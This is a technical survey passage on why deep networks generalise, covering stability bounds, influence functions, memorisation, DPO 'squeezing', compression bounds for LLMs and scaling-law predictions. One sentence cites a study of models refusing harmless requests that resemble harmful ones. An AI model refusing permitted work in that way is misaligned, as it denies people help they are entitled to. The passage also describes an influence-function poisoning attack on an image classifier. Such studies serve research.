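Suppose a learner predicts new numbers between 0 and 1 by the mean of 100 training numbers. Replacing one training number moves the mean by at most 0.01 and changes the squared error by at most 0.02, so the expected gap is at most 0.02. A nearest-neighbour classifier is far less stable because it copies the label of the closest training example. Replacing that example can change the error on a new example from 0 to 1, so the bound on the expected gap is 1, which holds for any classifier.

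### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Hardt and colleagues applied the idea to stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs that use the same random order on datasets differing in one example. With n examples, a step picks the differing example with probability 1/n. If no gradient is longer than M, such a step moves the two sets of weights apart by at most 2ηM, where η is the learning rate. On every other step, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and η is not too large, that step cannot increase the distance between them. Adding up the steps gives a bound that the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) also reproduces:

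ε ≤ (2M²/n) × (sum of the learning rates over all steps)

With M = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten, whatever the value of n. It shrinks with more data only if the learning rate is lowered as well.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and two runs can then drift apart even on steps that use the same example. Each step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηβ, where β limits the curvature. With η = 0.01 and β = 10, that is a factor of 1.1 per step, or about 14,000 after 100 steps. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that the learning rate at step t is at most c/t. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until they reach the differing example, which happens within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n. By the time the runs separate, the learning rate is usually small. For losses between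 0 and 1, T steps of training then give, up to constants,

ε ≲ T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1)) / n

Fewer steps give a smaller bound, hence the paper's title. Weight decay also reduces the bound by lowering β, and dropout does so by lowering the typical size of an update. But few practitioners reduce the learning rate as quickly as 1/t.

The bound contains the number of steps, the learning rates, the number of examples and limits on the loss's slope and curvature, but nothing that depends on whether the labels are true. The random-label experiments of 2016 therefore count against it, even after allowing for the extra steps that random labels need. Those runs were at most about 3.5 times as long, and the bound grows more slowly than the number of steps. It must be at least 0.9 for random labels, so it is at least 0.26 for true ones, almost twice Inception's real gap. This holds even if the network met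 all the theorem's conditions.

In 2017, Ilja Kuzborskij and Christoph Lampert derived a stability bound that depends on the data, using the loss and curvature at the starting weights. Others have extended stability analysis to more optimisers, as in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026). Litman and Guo object that stability analysis requires limits on the slope of the loss that hold for all weights, which nobody has for real networks.

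### Influence functions

Uniform stability concerns the largest effect any training example could have, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of one particular example on one prediction. Statisticians developed influence functions decades ago for simpler models, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

Suppose the trained weights minimise the average loss over n examples, so the average gradient is zero. Removing an example z leaves a gradient of −∇ℓ(z)/n, where ℓ(z) is the loss on z. If the loss is roughly quadratic nearby, with Hessian H, the minimum moves by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/n. The loss on a test example z′ then changes by about

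(1/n) ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A positive value means z was helping the model with z′. The approximation can be checked on ten numbers with a mean of 5, one of which is 14. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient at 14 is −9. The formula therefore predicts that removing 14 lowers the mean by 0.9, and the actual drop is 1.

Koh and Liang used the formula to attack a classifier trained on 1,800 images to distinguish dogs from fish. They looked for a change to one training image, too small for a person to notice, that would reverse the prediction on a chosen test image after retraining. They succeeded for 57% of the test images that the model had classified correctly. But they had trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed network's features, which is a convex problem.

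In a deep network, the Hessian has many eigenvalues near zero and some below it, so its inverse is huge or doesn't exist. The usual remedy is to add a small constant, called damping, to every eigenvalue. Where the curvature is 0.001, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 1,000 without damping but only by about 91 with damping of 0.01, so the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi compared estimates with actual retraining in 2020 and found them fairly accurate in shallow networks but often poor in deeper ones. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that retraining was the wrong comparison. In their experiments, the formula instead gave a good estimate of the effect of removing an example while keeping the weights and the other predictions close to their current values.

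In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian that takes little computation to invert. For the smallest model they tested, the training texts with the most influence on an answer often just shared words with it. For the largest, they tended to share its theme, sometimes in another language. This is evidence about how larger models generalise, although nobody could check it by retraining a model of that size.

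A method called TracIn needs less computation and avoids the Hessian. It adds up the inner products of the two examples' gradients at several points during training. Ren and Sutherland (2024) mention in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that Mengzhou Xia and colleagues later used TracIn to search for the most influential examples for fine-tuning a language model. Training on the 5% of the data they selected often gave better results than training on all of it.

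### Rare examples worth memorising

Stability theory favours learners that depend little on any one example. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2019 that such learners can have unnecessarily high test error when the data contain many rare kinds of example.

Suppose there are 10,000 rare kinds of picture, each making up one in 50,000 of the data, so together they make up 20%. Suppose also that a learner that fits one picture of a kind labels the rest of that kind correctly, and that it guesses among ten labels when it has fitted none. In a training set of 50,000 pictures, about 3,680 of the kinds appear exactly once, and about as many never appear.

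| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every example | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6 points |
| Ignores kinds seen only once | 6.6% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |

The two learners have the same gap, but one makes twice as many test errors. Memorising a picture seen once does not help if it is mislabelled or a one-off oddity. But a learner that has seen only one picture of a kind cannot tell whether more will follow, and Feldman proved that when the frequencies have a long enough tail, not fitting examples seen only once lowers accuracy.

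In 2020 Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measured this in real networks. They defined an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network classifies it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. By the replacement argument above, the average score over the training set is essentially the generalisation gap. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so they trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data and, for each example, compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

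Removing the highly memorised examples from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs in which a single memorised training image had a large effect on the model's prediction for one test image, and the two images usually looked very similar. Some of the benefit of memorising may come from how the datasets were collected. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found that about 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, and memorising helps with those more than it would with independently collected photographs.

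### One training step

Removing an example and retraining measures its effect over a whole training run. Ren and Sutherland instead ask how a single gradient step on one example, x, changes the prediction on another, x′. Their formula for this change comes from 2022 work by Ren and colleagues.

A classifier first computes a score, or logit, zᵢ for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities πᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ). The step has three parts:

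- The loss on x has some gradient G with respect to the logits. For the usual logistic loss, G = π(x) − y, where y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. This is the gap between the prediction and the label.
- The weights move by −η ∇z(x)ᵀG, and this changes the logits at x′ by about −ηKG. Here K = ∇z(x′)∇z(x)ᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, now a matrix with a row and a column for each class.
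- The logarithm of πᵢ changes by the change in zᵢ minus the average change over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. The matrix A = I − 1πᵀ, with π taken at x′, performs this subtraction.

Putting these together gives

change in log π(x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x) + terms of order η²

Suppose a network sees a picture of a 4 and gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the labels 4, 9 and 0. Then G is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A training step on this picture with η = 0.1 also changes the network's output for a picture of a 9. If the two pictures are similar enough for K to be 4 times the identity matrix, the logits for the 9 change by 0.2, −0.12 and −0.08. If the probabilities for the 9 were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, they become about 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09, so training on a 4 has made the network more likely to call this 9 a 4. For a dissimilar picture, with K only 0.1 times the identity, the probabilities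 hardly change.

Ren and Sutherland found this pattern when they trained a LeNet on MNIST. When shown a 4, the network assigned extra probability to 9, and it did the same with other pairs of similar digits, such as 5 and 3. The effect faded as training approached convergence.

### Learning paths

The formula also explains an odd path that predictions can take during training. Ren trained a small network on data generated from three overlapping Gaussian clouds, for which he knew the true probability of each label at every point. When an example's assigned label was unlikely to be right, the network's prediction for it moved first towards the true probabilities and only later towards the assigned label.

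This zigzag comes from two influences, the example's neighbours and its own label. Early in training, G is large for every example, and the many neighbours with typical labels pull the prediction towards the truth. Once the network has fitted the neighbours, their G is close to zero, and the pull from the example's own label dominates. This gives a mechanism for Arpit and colleagues' 2017 observation that networks learn patterns before they memorise noise.

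Ren and his colleagues used the better predictions from the middle of training to improve test accuracy. They smoothed a network's predictions on each training example by averaging them over time, then trained a second network on these averages instead of the original labels. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 56.95% to 59.32% with the dataset's labels unchanged, and from 30.52% to 40.81% when 20% of the labels were wrong.

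### Fine-tuning language models

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so predicting a token is a classification problem whose input is all the preceding text. Ren and Sutherland therefore applied the same decomposition to every token of a given answer. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. During training, they tracked the probability of many other responses to 500 of the prompts.

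Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers made them steadily more likely. Rephrased versions and the rejected answers became more likely at first, then less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise to these answers' similarity to the preferred answer, and the later fall to the fact that probabilities must sum to one. Scrambled versions of the preferred answer, which are not similar to it in this sense, became less likely from the start.

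The probabilities of answers to other training questions also kept rising, even when the answers were paired with the wrong prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this contributes to hallucination, since a model could use facts from an answer to an unrelated question. They measured these probabilities but did not test how often the models generated such answers.

### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Several groups had noticed that both probabilities often fall. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, almost every response they tracked became less likely, so they looked for the outputs that had gained probability.

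Suppose a model predicting one token gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, "maybe" 0.25 and "no" 0.05, and training penalises "no" by gradient ascent on its loss. A step of size one adds π − y to the logits, where π is the vector of these probabilities and y is 1 for "no" and 0 for the others.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.81 |
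| maybe | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.18 |
| no | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

"Maybe" loses more probability than "no", although the step raised its logit and nothing penalised it. The logit of "yes" rose further, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits. For a small step, a token other than the penalised one gains probability only if its own probability exceeds

Σ πⱼ² − (probability of the penalised token)

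Here that threshold is 0.555 − 0.05 = 0.505, and only "yes" is above it. If the probabilities were 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the threshold would be slightly below zero, and a step of size one would raise "maybe" from 0.25 to about 0.29. The damage is therefore greatest when training penalises an output that already has a low probability.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a linear classifier on fixed features, the probability of the penalised option always falls and that of the most likely other option always rises. In one language model, the log-probability of the tokens the model ranked highest rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO, while the log-probabilities of the other responses fell.

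The proof leaves out the preferred answer. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, DPO's two gradients combine so that the π terms cancel. If "maybe" is preferred to "no" in the table, a unit step raises the logit of "maybe" by 1, lowers that of "no" by 1 and leaves that of "yes" unchanged, so the probability of "maybe" rises to 0.49. Squeezing requires the tokens to follow different text, as they usually do once two answers have diverged. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two gradients to later work.

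They also tested a remedy, fine-tuning the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO so that DPO would no longer be penalising unlikely text. This made the model worse at first, and its answers won only 47% of comparisons with the standard method, as judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO they won 69%, or 60% as judged by Claude. Since training on bad answers seems an unlikely way to improve a model, the improvement is fairly good evidence for the explanation.

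Later work has used the analysis to find other remedies. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected answers that the model already separates easily, because DPO does not reduce their gradients enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces it to errors that grow quickly along directions of high curvature, and uses a form of SAM to limit squeezing. According to *SPS* (2026), squeezing may also explain why language models stop exploring alternative solutions during reinforcement learning. Ren describes a related problem in reinforcement learning, where wrong answers often contain correct steps and penalising those steps can make correct answers less likely.

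Researchers usually have to simplify the formula to apply it to whole answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, applies it only to the first token of the response.

### From single steps to test error

If x is a training example and x′ a test example, the decomposition describes how one training step on x changes the prediction on x′, which is a small part of generalisation. Adding up these changes over all the steps should then give the test prediction at the end of training. With squared error and a fixed K, this is kernel regression, whose expected test error theorists can calculate. If K changes during training, they also need to know how it changes.

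Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. On MNIST, they computed K for 200 images throughout training. Its overall size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others was generally stable after the early passes through the data. Computing K for a language model would have taken too much computation, so they used the observed changes in predictions to track a lower bound on its size.

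A stable ranking is enough to explain why training on a 4 affects the output on a 9 more than on a 0, but not to predict test error. Suppose a network starts with an output of zero and is trained on one example x with label 1 until it fits. With a fixed kernel K, its output at x′ ends at K(x′, x)/K(x, x). Whether that ratio is 0.8 or 0.2, the ranking of test examples by how much x influences them could be the same, but if the correct output at x′ is 1, the squared error is 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. The size of K also doesn't show whether the influence helps or harms.

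Some researchers look for a measurement during training that predicts test performance, without using the kernel. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. For each training problem, they measured how often the model reached the right answer before it began to copy the worked solution exactly. The average over the training set predicted test accuracy well across models, datasets and training settings. Adding mainly the kinds of problem that scored low was 1.5 to 2 times as data-efficient as adding problems at random. The measure separates problems the model can work out from those it has only memorised, which final training accuracy cannot do. However, it requires a training run and does not explain why the model learns to solve some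 problems before it memorises them.

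## Bounds for language models and the dispute over what theory should predict, 2022 to 2026

While many theorists studied single solutions and single training steps, others kept improving classical bounds. A non-uniform bound becomes looser as the number of bits needed to describe the trained function increases, so finding a shorter description of a trained network gives a better guarantee. By 2024 this approach had produced non-vacuous bounds for language models with 70 billion parameters.

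### Charging a network for its length

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built the compression into training. They draw random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix M, neither of which depends on the data. Training then adjusts only a short list of numbers w, which determines all the network's weights:

θ = θ₀ + Mw

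Anyone who has the random seed can rebuild the network from w. Lotfi and colleagues round each entry of w to one of a few values, which they also learn during training. They store the result with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values than on rare ones. Finally, they add the bits that record the settings they searched over, such as the length of w. If the whole description takes ℓ bits, the penalty in the bound is at most

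ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ

where the second term pays for marking where the description ends.

Their best network for MNIST takes up 380 bytes, or about 3,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the square-root form of the bound adds about 13 percentage points to the training error for a network of that length. A tighter version of the theorem gave a total bound of 11.6%, including training error.

| Dataset | Error of guessing | Best earlier method | New bound | New bound, after pretraining on other images |
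|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

The bounds are still far above the error rates of ordinary networks, such as ResNet-110's 6.4% on CIFAR-10, but they do change with the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% for every length of w. When they shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks became harder to compress and lost their advantage over plain ones.

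A well-known way to get much smaller bounds is to train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on it, and compute the bound from the remaining examples. For CIFAR-10 this gives 16.6%. Lotfi and colleagues argue that such a bound explains very little, because almost all the learning happens while training the first network, which the bound does not account for. They got competitive figures by measuring only that network's error on the remaining examples, which is ordinary validation.

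### Language models

A language model's loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that token. This loss has no upper limit, but the classical bounds require one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore mixes the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. If the guess has a weight of 0.1 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, the loss on a token cannot exceed about 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises it by at most 0.15 bits.

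They trained versions of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. To make the models compressible, they required the change in each weight matrix to be low-rank, confined the changes to a random subspace as before, or did both.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Loss on held-out text (bits per token) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 4.35 | 70.76 |
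| Low-rank changes | 11.21 | 13.09 |
| Random subspace | 13.85 | 14.59 |
| Both restrictions | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Guessing | 15.62 | – |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, and Lotfi and colleagues present them as mathematical proof that such models generalise beyond their training text. But the proof applies to a compressed model that is much worse than the usual one and often writes ungrammatical text. At 4.35 bits, GPT-2 is effectively choosing among about 20 tokens, and at 10.53 bits among about 1,500.

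They also report that larger models get better bounds. Four models with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10, compared with 12.12 for the small model. These differences are tiny, and the bounds on how often the model's top choice is wrong do not show the same trend (96.4% for the smallest model and 96.5% for the largest).

### Counting tokens instead of documents

Those bounds treat each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived a bound that counts each token as an example. For a fixed model, the difference between the loss on a token and the loss expected given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text is. A running total of these differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality,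 a relative of Hoeffding's, limits how far it is likely to stray from zero. The n in the bound is then the number of tokens rather than the number of documents.

This allows much longer descriptions, so the models no longer need special training. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for versions of the published LLaMA 2 models that store each weight in 2 bits, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

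| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on errors in the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the lowest training loss but the worst bound. If mixing with a uniform guess limits the loss to a range of 18 bits, the length term is about 1.1 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 bits for the 70-billion-parameter one. This increase outweighs the larger model's better fit. Choosing a model by this bound would therefore give the wrong one, as it did with the finite-class bound for the two image networks in Khodak's lecture.

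The guarantee also applies only to contexts in the training data. It concerns how well the model would predict the next tokens if someone kept those contexts and drew a new next token for each. After fifty words of a famous poem, the new token would almost certainly be the same as the original, so a model that had merely memorised the poem would predict it well.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is usually uncertain, especially at the start of a sentence, and that a model can't predict new tokens well just by storing old ones. For the GPT-2 family, they also estimated the quantity they bound and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. But the family has only four sizes, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy across them. Their comparison with Markov chains, which predict from the last few tokens using stored frequencies,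 is more convincing. The best bound for a Markov chain was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for a compressed GPT-2 that could use long contexts.

### Bounds that improve with scale

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked how the bound changes as models and datasets grow together. For a given amount of computation, the lowest test loss comes from training on about 20 tokens per parameter. With b bits per parameter, the description then costs

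C = (b ln 2) / 20

per training token, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Earlier token-level bounds grow with √C. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies from token to token, and this makes the largest term proportional to C itself:

gap ≤ C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding the weights)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ measures the variation in the loss, and the third term is the amount that limiting the worst-case loss adds to the bound.

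For a typical model with 3 bits per parameter, they estimate the four terms at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, a total of 1.8. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. They also computed the bound for the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, storing each weight in 4 bits. They left out the largest because it no longer worked properly after rounding. At 4 bits, the main term is about 1.5 nats for every model size, and the third term does not change with size either. Only the variation in the loss and the loss added by rounding shrink with scale, so the bound on the gap improves slightly as models grow.

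Finzi and colleagues argue that the main term should shrink too, by estimating how much information a model absorbs. In their thought experiment, a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who has the same untrained network. The sender encodes each token with the current network's prediction, using a number of bits equal to its loss, and then both sides train on that token. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained network. Encoding the text with the trained network would have taken fewer bits. The difference, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level, is an estimate of the information in the network.

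If the loss falls towards its limit as D^(−0.37), where D is the number of tokens, this area grows as D^0.63. Ten times as much text puts only about 4.3 times as much information into the model, so the information per token falls. For the Pythia models, the resulting bound is worse than the one from rounding, and extrapolation suggests that it would become the better of the two only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument also relies on the shape of the loss curve without deriving it. Finzi and colleagues say that the argument provides evidence that the complexity is low but does not explain why.

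These bounds succeed in a setting where the puzzle of 2016 is much weaker. ResNet-110 had 34 parameters for every training example, whereas the 1.2-trillion-token dataset has about 170 tokens for every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. That many random tokens would contain about 18 trillion bits, and the 2-bit version of the model can store 14 billion, so it could memorise less than 0.1% of them. Language models also typically see most of their text only once. The loss on each batch, measured just before the update, is therefore an estimate of the loss on new text, and this alone keeps the gap between training and test loss small. For such a model, theory mainly needs to explain why the loss itself gets so low.

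### Wilson's case for the old theory

Wilson, a co-author of all four of these papers on compression bounds, argued in 2025 that overparameterisation, benign overfitting and double descent need no new theory. He says a learner should combine a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones, so that it can fit complicated data but will choose a simple function when the data allow it. He points out that other kinds of model can do this too.

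Suppose, for example, that a learner can choose a polynomial of any degree, storing each coefficient in 8 bits, and that there are 1,000 training examples. A straight line has two coefficients, so its penalty in the non-uniform bound is about 0.08 at 95% confidence (ignoring the few bits that state the degree). A polynomial of degree 999 can pass through any 1,000 points, but its penalty is about 1.7, which makes the bound vacuous. A learner that chooses the line gets the same penalty whether or not the class also contains the polynomial of degree 999.

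Double descent is consistent with the same account, because a model well past the peak can fit the training data exactly in many ways, and a preference for small norms or short descriptions can lead to a fit that generalises well. Lotfi and colleagues found that their 2022 bounds were tight enough to reproduce the double descent curve.

This account explains well why generalisation is possible, and it shows that a large parameter count is not a paradox in itself. It doesn't explain why ordinary training ends at compressible solutions. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers imposed compressibility by letting training adjust only w. The bound for normally trained GPT-2 was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing, even though that network predicts text much better than the compressed ones. Either it has a short description that nobody has found, or its success doesn't depend on having one.

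Simon and colleagues expect something like Wilson's picture to prove right, and they expect the same of attempts to explain learning as compression. But they want to know how the architecture and the training process produce the preference. They list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises any precise measure of complexity, and if so which one.

### Worst cases along the training path

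Other recent bounds still consider the worst case, but only over the weights that training passes through. The survey by Leroux and colleagues compares ways of measuring how complex that path is. One treats the weights at each step as a point and measures the length of the shortest tree that joins all the points. The tree is shorter when the weights stay in a few small clusters than when they keep moving. Another measure, positive magnitude, is roughly the number of points that look distinct at a chosen resolution.

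With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in weight space, and a tree of total length 100, the terms that depend on the tree come to only about 0.05. The difficulty is still the term for how strongly the path depends on the training data. This term stays below 0.1 only if the path carries no more than about 160 bits of information about the whole dataset, whose labels alone can hold 166,000 bits if there are ten classes.

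The 2026 version relies instead on the path's stability, which nobody has shown for deep networks used in practice. If changing one training example shifts the loss by at most 1/n anywhere on the path, the bound on the average gap in the same worked example is about 0.37. That bound falls only as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

### No Free Lunch

Ebtekar and colleagues argued in September 2026 that all such accounts are incomplete. They start from the No Free Lunch theorem, whose simplest form is a counting argument. Suppose an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range, and we have seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that agree with these observations, 19¹⁵ return 0 for 0, 19¹⁵ return 1, and so on for every other value. Without some further assumption, the observations give no reason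 to prefer one value over another.

Most people would guess f(x) = x. But the function

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19

fits just as well and returns 9 for 0. Classical theory recommends a small hypothesis class, and there are 361 straight lines modulo 19. There are also 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x², and the second function is one of them. Uniform convergence gives both classes the same guarantee against overfitting. It does not tell us which of them contains a good approximation to the truth.

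A soft preference over a flexible class, by contrast, can always fit the data, but it avoids overfitting only if the preference suits the problem. The preference cannot be learned from experience alone, because learning from past problems which functions to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the argument to evolution too. If a population of creatures starts with every possible function equally represented, those that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth day.

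Their answer is Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs, in which a k-bit program has a weight of about 2^(−k). If some k-bit program predicts well, the mixture soon predicts almost as well, because its total loss exceeds the program's by at most about k bits. Over a million tokens, a 1,000-bit program can therefore beat the mixture by an average of at most about 0.001 bits per token. However, program length depends on the programming language, and almost any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language.

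Ebtekar and colleagues measure a description's length relative to the information a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has a copy needs only the three words "Text of Hamlet" to specify it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform a version of Solomonoff induction that uses this measure only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data.

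The counting argument is correct, and it fairly answers anyone who thinks a bound alone explains success. The bounds still hold for any prior chosen in advance, though a bad prior makes them vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues use the same Solomonoff prior in their compression bounds. The positive proposal is harder to test. Solomonoff induction is not computable, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe their evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it as preliminary. Even if these systems do, someone would still have to show how gradient descent on a transformer produces the approximation.

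### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon and colleagues argued for a "learning mechanics", modelled on the branches of physics called mechanics. It would use the equations of training to closely predict the typical values of a few measurable quantities, such as the loss, the sharpness or the overall geometry of the hidden features. They give this priority over worst-case bounds. The successes they cite include central flows and the hyperparameter transfer rules.

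The 2026 manifesto calls it "all but hopeless" to follow individual parameters in a practical system. It compares such a system to a gas, whose pressure and temperature obey a simple law although no one can track its molecules. This seems to conflict with Ren's description of theory as moving towards a more microscopic viewpoint, but part of the conflict is over words. Ren doesn't track single parameters either, and his thesis and the manifesto agree that theory should study training as it happens and be more like physics than mathematics. They differ in what they aim to explain. Ren and Sutherland set out to explain things like why preference training lowers the probability of one particular answer, which an average over the whole dataset would not show.

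Lawrence Chan, who also wrote the LessWrong retrospectives on the 2016 and 2019 papers, says in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) that the manifesto has not convinced him of the claim in its title. He finds the case that there will be some theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. So far, he writes, learning mechanics has mainly been used to explain results that experimenters already had. The exception is hyperparameter transfer, and he thinks people could have found those rules by experiment or from a toy model. He adds that learning mechanics is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it would fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded.

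A few days later he partly took this back. He had since read the work on infinitely wide networks that learn features, and found that the transfer rules came from several years of research by different groups, not from one person, as he had remembered. He now credited that tradition with cumulative progress and experimentally confirmed predictions. He still thought researchers were far from establishing a theory that explains why gradient descent on overparameterised networks generalises.

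One commenter on the first review argued that if such sophisticated theory explains so little about the best language models, the missing part is probably a theory of data. Chan replied that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that an explanation must take the data into account. Chan added that the learner matters too, since a rock does not generalise from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues similarly want a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it.

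### Predicting scaling exponents

Chan's complaint about explaining known results suggests a test, which is to predict a number before anyone trains the network. Scaling laws supply the numbers. In a form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, the test loss of a language model with N parameters and D training tokens is

E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A later refit put β at about 0.37, so ten times as much data cuts the last term to 43% of its size. The value depends on the form of the fit. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had used a version without E in 2020 and got 0.095 for data, so a theory has to specify which exponent it is predicting.

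Theorists can pass the test for kernel regression. With n examples, the regression learns roughly the n components of the target that the kernel weights most heavily, and the error is the sum of the squared sizes of the rest. If those squared sizes fall as i^(−1.3), the error falls as n^(−0.3), so ten times as much data halves it. A 2025 method by Karkada and colleagues calculates such learning curves from statistics of the raw images, without training a model.

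For networks that learn features, most proposals have required measuring a trained model. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan assumed that the data lie near a surface with d dimensions. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N pieces, each about N^(−1/d) wide. Approximating a smooth function by a linear one on each piece gives an error proportional to the width squared, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). They estimated d from the internal activations of trained networks, so their result is a relation between two measured quantities rather than a forecast.

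Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. They assumed that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), which gives a model with room for N skills an excess loss of order N^(−α). A model trained on D examples encounters only the skills with frequencies above about 1/D, so its excess loss is of order D^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent for parameters therefore predicts the exponent for data. Kaplan's value of 0.076 for parameters implies 0.071 for data, but he measured 0.095.

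Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues came closer in 2026, in work that Simon and colleagues cite as recent progress. They start from two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance between them, as distance^(−b), and the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as the model sees more context, as length^(−g). A correlation is detectable only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which is about 1/√D. A model trained on D tokens can therefore make use of context up to a length of about D^(1/(2b)), and its excess loss falls as

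D^(−g/(2b))

With b = 1 and g = 0.4, for example, a hundred times as much text makes ten times as much context usable and cuts the excess loss to 40% of its previous value. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the exponents measured in small language models trained from scratch on two collections of text well.

This comes closest to a forecast for language models, but it covers only the exponent for data, and only when the model is large enough not to be the limit. Most long contexts occur just once, so researchers cannot measure the second property by counting, and in practice they estimate it using a model that has already been trained. The formula also does not include the network, whereas Simon and colleagues note that exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimiser as well as the data. In April 2026 they wrote that no framework could yet predict exponents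 robustly across realistic settings.
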